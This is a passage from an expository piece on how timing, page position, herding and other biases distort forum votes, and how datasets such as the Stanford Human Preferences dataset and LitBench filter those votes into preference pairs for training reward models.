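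One upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and one downvote lowered it by 5%. The gain from an upvote is about three points, since Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* put the average score of the upvoted posts at a little over 32. But at least half of all posts finished with a score of 2 or less. The average gain therefore comes mostly from a small number of posts that scored very high, and an upvoted post was about 25% more likely than an untreated one to reach 2,000. A dataset that keeps only high-scoring posts would contain many of these lucky posts. The timing of the vote made little difference within the first hour.

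The same researchers also treated 96,486 comments. A downvote cut the final score by 37% on average, while an upvote had no clear effect on the average. They suggest that a single downvote may push a new comment out of the 200 on display. This would explain why their result differs from that of Muchnik and colleagues, whose readers could still see the downvoted comments and correct the vote.

The 37% figure calls for some caution. The program was supposed to assign comments to the three groups with equal probability, but 35,704 were in the upvote group and only 28,952 in the untreated group. Chance almost never produces a gap that large, so the program may have lost comments from some groups more than others. The three groups of posts, by contrast, were nearly equal in size.

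### Influence or visibility?

An upvote on Reddit raises the score that readers see and moves the post to where more people see it. Glenski and Weninger planted votes on Reddit posts, and they believe the resulting rise in scores came largely from visibility, because most Reddit votes are upvotes and more viewers therefore usually mean a higher score. Their experiment could not test this directly, since every planted vote changed both the displayed score and the post's visibility.

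Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, had come closer to separating the two in 2006. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

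The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in a different random order, so download counts could influence people but not a song's position. In the second, the worlds with download counts listed songs from most to least downloaded.

In both versions, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in each of the eight worlds than in the group without counts. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger in the second version. Songs that did well without counts never did very badly in the worlds, and songs that did badly without counts never did extremely well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

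| Experiment | Could people see earlier choices? | Did earlier choices change position? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | Yes | No | An upvote raised the final rating by 25%; a downvote had little net effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | Yes | Yes | An upvote raised the final score by 11%; a downvote lowered it by 5% |
| Salganik and colleagues, first version | Yes | No | Success was more unequal and less predictable than without counts |
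| Salganik and colleagues, second version | Yes | Yes | Success was more unequal and less predictable still |

Seeing other people's choices is enough to distort the result, and sorting by those choices makes the distortion worse. We can't tell from the table how much each effect contributes, because the 11% and the 25% come from different sites, whose users have different habits, and sorting the songs by downloads also made the counts more noticeable. Downloading a song is also a bigger commitment than voting, and people may follow others more when a choice commits them to nothing.

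A thread on Reddit runs only once, so its scores are one of many outcomes that the same comments and readers might have produced. The worlds show this variation in votes, which no single forum could.

Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to separate the influence of earlier votes from the effect of position without running an experiment. They used about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites, on mathematics, English usage and computer problems. These sites sort answers by score, so answers with more early upvotes usually appear higher on the page, and the quality of an answer affects both its early votes and its position. Ordinary regression, which measures how later votes vary with early votes and position, would count some of the effect of quality as influence from earlier votes.

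The researchers instead used instrumental variables, a method from economics. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments were how soon an answer came after the question and whether it was the first, second or third to arrive. Prompt answers have more time to collect early votes, and the researchers argued that promptness itself doesn't make people vote for an answer weeks later. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from its arrival time and order alone, then related later votes to these predictions, which leaves out differences that come from quality.

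Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. Roughly half of the apparent herding therefore had another cause, most likely that good answers got votes throughout. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Hogg and Lerman, cited by Dev and colleagues. In that experiment, which used paid participants, visible votes affected popularity about half as much as position did.

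The result holds only if an answer's time of arrival is unrelated to its quality. On the mental health forums, replies from the first half hour were worse than later ones, and if quick answers on Stack Exchange are also worse, the estimates are inaccurate. Dev and colleagues adjusted for each writer's reputation, but admit that it is an imperfect measure of expertise. Voters also do not always follow the ranking. According to a study of Amazon reviews by Sipos and colleagues, which the paper also cites, reviews got more votes when they were ranked too high or too low, and the votes tended to move them towards the correct position.

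### Titles, authors, reposts and organised voting

Many people vote on a Reddit post after reading only its title, as most of the votes in the browser-extension study suggested. In *Judging a book by its cover*, Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022) paired posts that had appeared on the same forum within 30 minutes of each other and trained a model to pick the higher-scoring one from the titles alone. Across 16 forums, its accuracy ranged from 58% on r/funny to 76% on r/relationships, where people ask for advice about their partners and families.

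These figures do not mean that titles cause that much of the difference. A title on r/relationships also describes the problem, and on r/AskReddit the title is the whole post, so voting on it is voting on the content. Voting on the title instead of the content is a greater concern on r/news and r/worldnews, where the post links to an article and the model was right 64% and 66% of the time. But nobody varied the titles at random, and a title about an important event may score higher because the event is important.

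Reposts offer a better comparison because the content stays the same. Dev and colleagues cite Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The difference must have come from the title, the timing, the audience or luck. Gilbert looked only at links that eventually succeeded, however, so half of all ignored links would not necessarily do well on a second try. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that a repost is unlikely to do well if it follows a highly visible success, so its low score may mean only that readers have seen it before.

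A writer's status can also affect the score. Stack Exchange shows each writer's reputation score beside an answer, along with gold, silver and bronze badges. Skilled people earn more badges and also write better answers, so Dev and colleagues used another instrument to separate the two effects, the popularity of the questions a person had answered in the past. They reasoned that a popular question brings its answerers more votes whatever their skill. They estimated that a writer's reputation score had a small effect on the votes for a new answer, while gold badges had a large effect, 1.6 to 2.2 times what ordinary regression suggested.

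It is surprising that ordinary regression gave the smaller estimate, because if skilled writers earn both badges and votes, it should overstate the effect of badges. One possible reason is that the data record the badges a person held when writing, while voters see the badges held when they vote, and imprecise measurements usually shrink an estimate. Another is that people who answer popular questions are good at spotting what will win votes, in which case the instrument is flawed. The estimates for the English site also ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the measure of popularity. Badges probably attract votes, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

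On Reddit, most people submit too rarely to become known. When Hessel and colleagues predicted winners using only the posters' past activity and success, they were right just 55% to 61% of the time on five of the six forums. On the sixth, a small nail art community called r/RedditLaqueristas, this method was right 68% of the time, slightly better than predictions based on the pictures and captions. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected fame or practice.

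Organised voting deliberately exploits all of these mechanisms. Glenski and Weninger's bot voted on Reddit for five months. They checked periodically that the site had not blocked it, and were confident that its votes counted. A single vote raised the average post's score by 11%, so a group that votes together soon after a post appears could presumably do more. During the experiment, Reddit blurred the displayed totals of upvotes and downvotes to confuse spammers, but assured the researchers that the score itself was accurate. The experiment measured the effect of a planted vote, not how common planted votes are on Reddit, and someone who downloads the scores later cannot tell which votes were planted.

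### One thread, hour by hour

This invented thread combines timing, position and herding. Comment A arrives as the thread opens, and comment B arrives two hours later. People like them equally, so 6% of each comment's readers upvote it and 1% downvote it. The page puts the comment with the higher score first. Every visitor reads that comment, and 40% also read the one below. Once a comment starts an hour with a score above 50, herding raises the share of its readers who upvote it from 6% to 7.5%.

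| Hour | Visitors | Readers of A | Score of A | Readers of B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 20 | – | – |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 | – | – |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 135 | 400 | 20 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 | 174 | 240 | 32 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 213 | 80 | 44 |

A finishes with almost five times B's score. If every visitor had read both comments and ignored the displayed scores, A would have finished with 180 and B with 110, because B missed the first 1,400 visitors. A's better position lowers B's score from 110 to 44, and herding raises A's from 180 to 213. Position contributes most to the ratio between the scores here, but that depends on the assumptions. Timing would have mattered more, for example, if more visitors had come in the first two hours.

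Sorting by "best" would still have ranked A above B, because A has at least as high a proportion of upvotes and many more votes. If B had arrived first and A two hours later, their scores would have been swapped.

A was posted first, so its higher final score doesn't by itself show that people much preferred it. A higher score for B would have been far more informative, because B was posted later and its lead could not have come from a head start. For this reason, some datasets use only pairs in which the later comment scored higher.

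## Turning votes into preference pairs

Requiring the later comment to have the higher score is one step in a longer procedure for turning a forum's votes into preference pairs, and two public datasets follow most of that procedure. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums where people ask questions about subjects such as cooking, law and physics. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to r/WritingPrompts, where one person posts an idea for a story and others write it. It has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

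Askell and colleagues relied mostly on upvotes, but both newer datasets add steps to remove pairs in which the higher score probably has a cause other than readers liking the text more. Each step leaves less data, and some introduce new errors.

### Choosing threads and setting a minimum score

The Stanford researchers chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually ask a question and people value answers for being helpful. They also wanted answers to have some objective basis, so r/askscience qualified and r/AskAmericans did not. In a forum like r/askscience, an upvote is more likely to mean that an answer helped than that it was funny.

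The researchers left out posts that linked to other pages, posts that had been edited, and comments by moderators or by the person who asked the question. Voters on an edited post may have read different versions of the question, and votes on a moderator's comment may reflect the writer's role more than the text. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a forum's top 1,000 posts, so the researchers started from those and searched for up to 25 similar posts for each. The dataset therefore over-represents subjects that were already popular.

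The next step is to set a minimum score, because a comment with no votes may be bad, or nobody may have seen it. The Stanford researchers required at least 10 points for the post and 2 for each comment. Reddit starts every comment at 1 point, so each comment needed at least one more upvote than downvotes. Fein and colleagues required at least 10 upvotes for each story.

The minimum score also supports the next step, which assumes that extra viewers raise a comment's score. That is true only if readers approve of the comment on balance. If 2% of viewers upvote a comment and 3% downvote it, it loses 10 points with 1,000 viewers but only one with 100. An equally disliked comment posted later would then count as preferred because fewer people had seen it.

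### Requiring the later text to win

The developer keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring text appeared later, since an earlier text may owe its higher score entirely to its head start. One line of the Stanford documentation states this rule backwards, but the introduction and the data field definitions make clear that the preferred comment is the later one.

Some developers ignore when answers were posted. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange by picking two answers to a question at random and preferring the one with the higher score. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote.

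### Requiring a gap in scores

A small lead in upvotes may be luck. Suppose readers like two texts equally and the same number of people see each, so each upvote is equally likely to go to either. Six upvotes will split at least as unevenly as 4 to 2 about 69% of the time. Sixty upvotes will split at least as unevenly as 40 to 20 only about 1% of the time, although the ratio is the same. Requiring a minimum ratio therefore does little to rule out luck unless the developer also sets a reasonably high minimum score.

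Fein and colleagues dropped pairs in which the lead was less than 25% of the higher score. The narrowest pair that passes both this rule and their minimum has 14 upvotes against 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 54% of the time. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) used a Stack Exchange question only if one of its answers had at least 30% more upvotes than another. The Stanford dataset includes pairs with any lead, but its creators recommend training on those where one comment has at least twice the other's score.

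They support this with a test on the cooking forum. A model trained only on pairs with a ratio of 2 or more, and on at most five pairs per post, predicted close contests better than one trained on more data. The test changed both the ratio cutoff and the limit per post, so the limit may explain part of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues found that the size of the score difference had almost no effect. They sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in score, trained a model on each group and tested every model on the same five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 70.3% for pairs one or two votes apart and between 70.7% and 71.3% for the groups with larger gaps. Both this result and the Stanford one can be right, because these benchmarks measure things like correct answers and people's choices between chatbots, while the Stanford test measured how well a model predicted further votes from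 the same forum.

An experiment on label errors helps explain why small gaps do so little harm. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, took four preference datasets that did not come from forum votes and swapped the preferred and rejected texts in a random 30% of the pairs. Reward models trained on the altered data still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. Their predictions moved closer to 50%, but they still ranked most pairs correctly.

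When two texts have close scores, chance votes act much like these random swaps, whereas differences in exposure can consistently favour the same kind of text. A developer with little data should therefore lower the required score gap before they stop correcting for timing and length.

### Capping pairs, balancing length and splitting by thread

A thread with 5 comments contains 10 possible pairs, and one with 50 comments contains 1,225. Without a limit, a few busy threads could dominate the training data. The Stanford researchers collected at most 50 comments per post and suggest using only a few pairs per post. The same comment can also appear in many pairs, so a model can easily memorise it instead of learning what readers liked about it. They therefore also recommend fewer passes through the data. LitBench's training set has much less repetition, since its 50,309 stories appear in an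 average of 1.7 pairs each.

Length needs attention because a model can detect it easily. Among the LitBench pairs that met the minimum score, the score gap and the time rule, the longer story won in 65.25%. Fein and colleagues sorted these pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length, then removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time at any given difference. This must have removed at least 30% of the pairs, because each of the 34.75% in which the shorter story won can balance only one in which the longer story won.

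Balancing the pairs by length may have removed some real preference. Longer answers often reflect more effort, as Wang and colleagues point out, and readers may like them for good reasons. A model trained on balanced pairs gains nothing by favouring longer answers in general, even if readers prefer them.

The alternative is to rely on a very large dataset. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed level and the second kept rising, so the model came to rely less on length. But Wang and colleagues had 15 million pairs, over 300 times as many as LitBench.

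Finally, the developer splits the data into training and test sets, keeping each thread whole. If a thread were in both, the model could pick a comment in testing because that comment had won in the training data. The Stanford researchers put 90% of each forum's posts in the training set and 5% in each of two sets for checking the model.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, show how much a model's score can be inflated when related examples appear in both training and testing. One of their tasks was to predict from public comments on proposed US regulations whether the agency would change the rule in response. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random comment that preceded a change above a random comment that didn't, with 0.5 meaning guesswork. The model scored 0.893 when comments on the same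 proposal could appear in both training and testing, and 0.602 when they could not, so most of its apparent skill came from recognising the proposal. The inflation would probably be smaller with votes, because comments on a proposal often all share one outcome and answers in a thread don't.

LitBench also splits by date, with training stories from before 2023 and test stories from 2023 or later. This makes it less likely that the test stories were in the original training data of the language models being tested.

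### A thread of five comments

This invented thread answers a question on a cooking forum.

| Comment | Posted after | Score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes | 1 | 6 |
| B | 5 minutes | 60 | 20 |
| C | 20 minutes | 24 | 150 |
| D | 45 minutes | 90 | 120 |
| E | 2 hours | 30 | 60 |

The five comments form ten pairs. The table below applies the Stanford minimum score of 2, the time rule and LitBench's required lead of 25% of the higher score.

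| Pair | Scores | Did the later comment score higher? | Lead as a share of the higher score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C, D or E | 1 against 24 to 90 | Yes | 96% or more | Four pairs dropped, because A is below the minimum |
| B and C | 60, 24 | No | 60% | Dropped |
| B and E | 60, 30 | No | 50% | Dropped |
| D and E | 90, 30 | No | 67% | Dropped |
| C and E | 24, 30 | Yes | 20% | Dropped, because the lead is too small |
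| B and D | 60, 90 | Yes | 33% | Kept, with D preferred |
| C and D | 24, 90 | Yes | 73% | Kept, with D preferred |

Two of the ten pairs remain. If the developer instead required one score to be at least twice the other, only D over C would remain. A limit of five pairs per thread makes no difference here.

Length balancing depends on the rest of the dataset. D is 100 words longer than B and 30 words shorter than C. The pair of D and B may have to be removed if the dataset has too many other pairs in which the preferred comment is about 100 words longer. All pairs kept from this thread go into the same split of the data, because a model trained on the preference for D over B might recognise D when comparing it with C.

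Comment B, with 20 words, scored 60 points, twice as many as E, but it appears only as a rejected comment because the minimum removed the one comment it could have beaten. Some of B's lead over C and E must have come from arriving first, but the filters discard the whole lead, including any part that arriving first doesn't explain.

### Problems with the time rule

In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a discussion on the Stanford dataset's web page, a user asked about comments that get more votes because Reddit puts them at the top. The dataset's creators replied that if a later comment has a higher score, it must have overcome this advantage at some point, even if it benefited from a high position afterwards. They concluded that the direction of the preference is valid, although early voters have more influence than others.

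This is too strong, because the rule ensures only that more people could have seen the earlier comment, not that more did. Suppose an old comment has earned 40 points from 800 readers, a net approval of 5%. A new comment arrives, and a few quick upvotes lift it to the top, which Reddit's default order allows. Of the next 2,000 visitors, all read the new comment and 40% also read the old one. If the new comment's net approval is 4.5%, it gains 90 points, while the old one gains another 40, for a total of 80. The later comment ends up with the higher score, although readers liked it slightly less.

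Herding can have the same effect without any change in position. Muchnik and colleagues measured a 25% rise after one planted upvote, which would cancel the advantage of an earlier comment with 25% more viewers. LitBench requires the winner to have at least a third more upvotes than the loser, which leaves little margin over an effect of this size. The Stanford recommendation of twice the score leaves much more.

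Discarding every pair in which the earlier text scored higher creates a different problem. The preferred text in the remaining pairs is always the later one, so anything typical of late comments will look like something readers prefer. The first comment in a thread, for example, can only appear as a rejected text.

The time rule can turn a slight bias towards short comments into a stronger bias towards long ones. Suppose readers have no preference in any of 1,000 pairs, but long comments take more time to write, so the later comment is the longer one in 600 pairs. The earlier comment gets the higher score 70% of the time because of its head start. If the developer uses all 1,000 pairs, the longer comment wins 460 of them, or 46%. The time rule keeps only the 300 pairs in which the later comment scored higher, and the longer comment wins 180 of those, or 60%.

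Something like this may explain why the longer story won in 65.25% of LitBench pairs, though readers may also have liked longer stories. Fein and colleagues could check by counting how often the later story is longer in all pairs, including those that the earlier story won. If the figure is also about 65%, the time rule could account for the whole imbalance. Their balancing removes the effect on length either way, but it doesn't remove other features of late texts, such as answers to objections that earlier comments raised.

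A developer can avoid much of this by pairing only texts that appeared at nearly the same time, as Hessel and colleagues did with pictures, and treating the higher-scoring one as preferred. This leaves enough pairs on a busy forum but few in a thread where replies arrive slowly over a day.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that forum pairs can be useful even without a time rule. A model trained on 800,000 of their Stack Exchange pairs correctly predicted people's choices between chatbot answers 62.8% of the time, slightly better than the openly available reward model they compared it with. A model trained on the same number of Reddit pairs, built in the same way, managed only 55.1%. They attribute the difference to the quality of the data. Timing could also contribute. Reddit threads are busy for a few hours, while people find Stack Exchange answers through search for years, so an hour's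 head start matters less on Stack Exchange.

### How well models learn the Stanford pairs

A language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the whole dataset, picks the preferred comment in 72–73% of test pairs, according to Stanford's documentation. The researchers also released two reward models called SteamSHP, which they trained on the Reddit pairs and on comparisons of chatbot replies from Anthropic. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, they trained the smaller one, with 780 million parameters, on only 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples. From Reddit they used only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, and no more than five per post. The smaller model was right 72.0% of the time, and the larger one 72.8%.

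Accuracy varied by forum, from 66.6% on r/AskBaking to 82.3% on r/AskSocialScience. The amount of training data does not explain the gap, because r/AskBaking had 44,007 training pairs and r/AskSocialScience had 2,706. But the r/AskSocialScience figure comes from fewer than 200 test pairs, so it could easily be off by five points.

In the web discussion, the dataset's creators pointed out that the pairs with larger score gaps are easier for a model to learn than Anthropic's comparisons, which come from individual raters. This shows that the labels are consistent, as expected when each combines many votes, but not that they measure liking. If late comments have a recognisable style, that style would also make the labels easier to predict, and a model that detected it would score better on the test pairs because they follow the same time rule.

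The researchers warn that a model trained on one forum does poorly on an unrelated one, for example when it learns from cooking votes and then judges advice about cars. But Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site did about as well on general benchmarks as one trained on the whole network. The benchmarks mostly reward correct and relevant answers, which a model might learn to recognize from any question-and-answer forum. Predicting what a particular forum will upvote also requires knowing that forum's tastes, so a developer building for car owners shouldn't expect cooking votes to be enough.

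The documentation lists several other limits. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. The preferred comment is not necessarily the more accurate one. Because the researchers excluded adult content and chose well-moderated forums, the data cannot teach a model to recognise harmful text. People might also have expressed different preferences if they had voted without seeing the current score.

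### LitBench and its test on new stories

Fein and colleagues tested their filters by training a small model of about 1 billion parameters on less filtered versions of the data. Without the time rule, accuracy on the LitBench test set levelled off at about 65%, even with 395,000 pairs. With the time rule but no length balancing, it levelled off at about 70% with 1.03 million pairs, and the model usually chose the longer story. The same model did better when trained on the 43,827 fully filtered pairs.

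The comparison shows that more data does not make up for these biases, but it overstates how much the filters improve the labels, because the test pairs had gone through the same filters as LitBench's training pairs. Long and short stories win equally often in the test, so a model that favours long stories must do badly, even if readers do favour them. The preferred story in the test is also always the later one, which gives an advantage to a model trained under the time rule. The versions differed in more than one respect, since the one without the time rule had no length balancing either. Only a test set labelled by people who read both stories side by side could show which version comes closest to readers' preferences.

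The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes in 78% of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 73%, among ten general-purpose language models that judged the stories without training on the dataset. Papers such as *EnGRICH* (2026) still use the test pairs to compare newer judges.

For the published version of the paper, Fein and colleagues (2026) also looked for story features that predict the winner. Voters tended to favour stories that describe the main character's thoughts and feelings in detail, and first-person narration counted against a story more than any other feature. These features alone predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Disliking first-person narration is not a universal standard of good writing, so the reward model probably learned some tastes particular to one forum.

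The researchers then tested whether the reward model could judge AI-written stories. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the reward model to find the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of the 64. A group of 46 paid readers in the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 readers for each pair. In the 2025 version of the paper, 57% of the choices went to the highest-ranked story and 41% to the lowest-ranked. The published version gives 56.4% and 43.6%.

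This result is modest, since any real difference in quality should be easiest to see between the top and bottom of 64 stories. With 400 to 520 choices, chance alone could move the result four or five points from an even split, and somewhat more because readers of the same pair tend to agree. The preference for the model's favourite is therefore probably real but small. The result is not directly comparable with the 78%, because individual readers disagree more than totals of many votes do, and stories by one AI model may differ less than stories by different people.

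Other tests of the reward model support the same conclusion. Fein and colleagues tried it on five existing sets of writing comparisons, which consist largely of AI-written text and edited drafts. It chose the preferred text 66.8% of the time on one set and between 47% and 54% of the time on the other four, compared with 50% for random guessing. A developer who wants to use such a model to improve an AI's stories would need new comparisons of that AI's writing, ideally made by readers from the target audience.

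## Checking that the labels measure liking

Even filtered votes may not measure what readers like. A developer can check by showing the same pairs of texts to people who can't see the votes, and counting how often they choose the one with the higher score. This measures how many labels are wrong. To find out why, the developer can search the texts for features that predict votes but have nothing to do with quality.

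### Votes against independent judgements

*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) ran such a comparison as an online game. Each player saw ten pairs of pictures with their titles, from one of eight Reddit picture forums. For each pair, players said which picture they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes, and they saw the real scores only after answering. The game chose the pairs and their left-right placement at random, so nobody could seek out a favourite. In about a week in 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

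The majority chose the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68.0% of pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 points. View counts from Imgur, which hosted many of the pictures, predicted the majority's choice about as well, at 64.7%.

Players agreed with the scores much more often when the score gap was large. When a picture from the top 5% of its forum met one from the bottom half, most players preferred the higher-scoring picture nearly 90% of the time. There were few such pairs, so this figure is less certain than the overall one. Most pairs were less than 20 percentile points apart, and for those the scores predicted players' preferences much less well. Glenski and colleagues concluded that score differences within a forum's top quarter were not meaningful.

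The 68% is an average over a particular mix of pairs. The researchers left out pairs of two low-scoring pictures because early testers found them too hard, and every pair included at least one picture from the top quarter. The figure would probably be higher in a dataset with wider gaps between the pictures' scores and lower in one full of near-ties.

Some of the disagreement also comes from the players. If 55% of all potential viewers prefer one picture, a majority of 51 randomly chosen players will favour it only about 76% of the time. Such narrow preferences were probably common, because players strongly agreed on only about a tenth of the pairs. Many players came from a Reddit forum for web games. They judged the pictures at least 18 months after they were posted. The researchers doubted that tastes in cats and dogs had changed much, but thought that tastes in bad design might have.

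Scores matched players' preferences better on smaller forums, perhaps because posts there have less competition for attention. But eight forums are too few to be confident of the pattern.

### An estimate from the votes themselves

Three years earlier, one of the game's creators had reached a more favourable conclusion. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded the votes and positions of posts on five Reddit forums and on Hacker News, a site for technology news, every ten minutes for about two weeks. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if the same number of people saw every article and nobody could see earlier votes. He then estimated this with a regression:

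expected votes in ten minutes = e^(position effect + article effect + age effect + displayed-score effect)

The effects are added in the exponent, so each one multiplies the number of votes, and this lets the formula separate exposure from approval. Suppose articles generally get four times as many votes in tenth place as in fortieth. If one article moves from fortieth to tenth and its votes rise from 2 to 8 per ten minutes, the regression attributes the whole increase to position, and its estimate of the article's quality doesn't change.

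Stoddard had no independent judgements from either site, so he tested the method on the song experiment by Salganik and colleagues. He fitted it to data from the worlds where people saw download counts, then used it to predict downloads in the group that did not see them. The predictions were too low overall but almost exactly proportional to the actual downloads.

He compared the estimated quality of articles on Reddit and Hacker News with their scores. The rank correlation ranged from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News. (Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, and unrelated rankings have a correlation of 0.) He found few mediocre articles among the most popular and few excellent articles with low scores.

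These correlations are easier to compare with the game's 68% when converted to the share of random pairs in which the higher-scoring article is the better one. If quality and score follow a joint bell curve, that share is about 69% at a correlation of 0.54 and 80% at 0.80. For r/pics, which was also in the game, it is about 72%. The two studies therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest. Part of the remaining difference comes from the choice of pairs, since two articles drawn at random are 33 percentile points apart on average, whereas most of the game's pairs were closer than 20.

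Stoddard's figures are probably also too high. He calculated quality from the same votes that make up the score, so an article that got lucky would look both better and more popular. On r/pics and r/news, he had to drop the displayed-score term because it produced implausible position effects, so any votes that came from herding on those forums counted as quality. He also had to exclude posts that disappeared before collecting enough votes. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

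Stoddard estimated what a site's own voters liked, while the game recorded what its players liked years later, and neither study can resolve that difference. If the two groups have different tastes, scores could match the voters well but the players poorly. The game is the more useful model for a developer because it compares votes with the judgement of people who did not cast them. But both studies covered pictures and links, not comments or stories.

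### What wrong labels do to a test score

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with labels that it did not see in training. Wrong labels limit this score. Suppose the labels match true preference 68% of the time, and a model is right about true preference with probability a. If the model's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, it agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

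agreement with labels = 0.68a + 0.32(1 − a)

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 64%, and a perfect one scores 68%. The last row of this table shows a model whose errors are related to the labels' errors.

| Model | Right about true preference | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Good | 80% | 61% |
| Very good | 90% | 64% |
| Perfect | 100% | 68% |
| Has learned a confounder | 69% | 79% |

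The last model picks the preferred text in 85% of the pairs with correct labels. In the pairs with wrong labels, it picks the wrong text 65% of the time, because it has learned what made those labels wrong. For example, it may recognise the style of early comments. It scores 11 points higher than the perfect model on the test, although it picks the preferred text far less often.

Real differences between models also look smaller on this test. A ten-point improvement in true accuracy raises agreement with the labels by only 3.6 points, and with 500 test pairs, chance alone can move a model's score by about four points in either direction.

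The Stanford models matched the votes in 72–73% of test pairs, and the best LitBench model matched them in 78%. These scores do not prove that the models learned confounders, because the 68% comes from unfiltered picture scores, and filtered labels on text may be more accurate. But if the LitBench model's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors, at least 78% of the labels must be correct. A developer can check whether that many are correct only by having people judge the same pairs.

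In the game, a single player's own preference matched the Reddit score only 54.0% of the time, far below the majority's 68%. The same formula gives this figure if a typical player agrees with the majority about 61% of the time. Tastes differ, so even perfect labels would often fail to match any one person's preference. Players did better, at 60.6%, when they guessed which picture had more votes. They evidently know something about what wins votes beyond what they like themselves, so a study of their preferences must not ask them to predict the winner.

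Wrong labels do less harm in training than in a test. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but in a test every wrong label counts against a model that gets the pair right. This may be why Wang and colleagues could train on close pairs almost as well as on the others, although the game suggests that close pairs have many more wrong labels. Close pairs are therefore more acceptable in training data than in a test set.

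### Searching the texts for other signals

Spangher and colleagues developed an audit to find what a model may have learned from preference labels besides what people prefer. They collected 2.8 million labelled texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and humour. For each task, they compared two models. The criteria model used only the scores a language model had given each text on written criteria and the results of some simple automatic checks. The full model learned directly from the texts and labels. They wanted to measure how much of people's preference the written criteria missed, so they had to make sure that the full model's advantage did not come from signals unrelated to quality.

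One task was to distinguish stories on r/WritingPrompts that had scored at least 10 from lower-scoring ones. Simple checks of the data showed that the phrase "reddit com r" appeared 10,834 times in the low-scoring group and 2,126 times in the other, largely because 1,957 of the low-scoring "stories" were notices that a moderator had removed something. A model could have learned to recognise these notices. The high-scoring stories were also 30% longer, so the researchers balanced the two groups by length.

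They did not fix one other problem, which is that votes can affect the text. Notes about edits appeared in 1,439 high-scoring stories and 866 low-scoring ones, because writers are more likely to edit a post that does well.

For less obvious signals, the researchers ran *channel tests* on each feature that seemed to predict votes, to check what it measured. In one test, they shuffled the words of every text and scored the texts again. Shuffling destroys plot and pacing but keeps length and vocabulary, so if a supposed measure of pacing still separates popular from unpopular stories, it must be measuring something else. In another test, they trained a simple classifier on short strings of characters and looked at which strings it relied on, which can expose things like the moderators' notices.

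*Path tests* check whether a feature predicts votes only because it correlates with something else. Suppose horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. First-person narration will then predict upvotes over the whole dataset, even if readers don't care about it. A path test stratifies the data by genre, so that horror stories are compared only with other horror stories. If first-person narration no longer predicts votes within each genre, genre explains the link.

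Finally, a language model judges whether each feature reflects the quality of the work or only the way the text was collected, selected or presented. The statistical tests alone flagged only six of 68 features that the researchers had already listed as irrelevant, so the audit depends heavily on the model's opinion of what should count as quality.

The researchers also tested the audit on a signal they had planted. They added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and wrote two criteria that detected it, one of them disguised as a measure of how well the joke ended. The audit flagged both of these criteria and none of 112 genuine ones. The shuffling test did not detect the footnote mark, but the character strings and the stratified comparison revealed it.

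### Removing the signals

Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of each irrelevant feature they identified in one of three ways. They stratified the data by features that appeared in more than 60% of the texts, and deleted notices, signatures and web links. For the remaining features, they used residualising, which subtracts the part of a model's score that those features can predict.

Suppose the full model scores story A at 0.70 and story B at 0.66. A regression based only on the stories' layout predicts 0.64 for A and 0.52 for B. Subtracting these predictions leaves 0.06 for A and 0.14 for B, so B now ranks higher. The researchers fitted the regression on stories written for other prompts, to keep it from memorising the stories whose scores it corrects.

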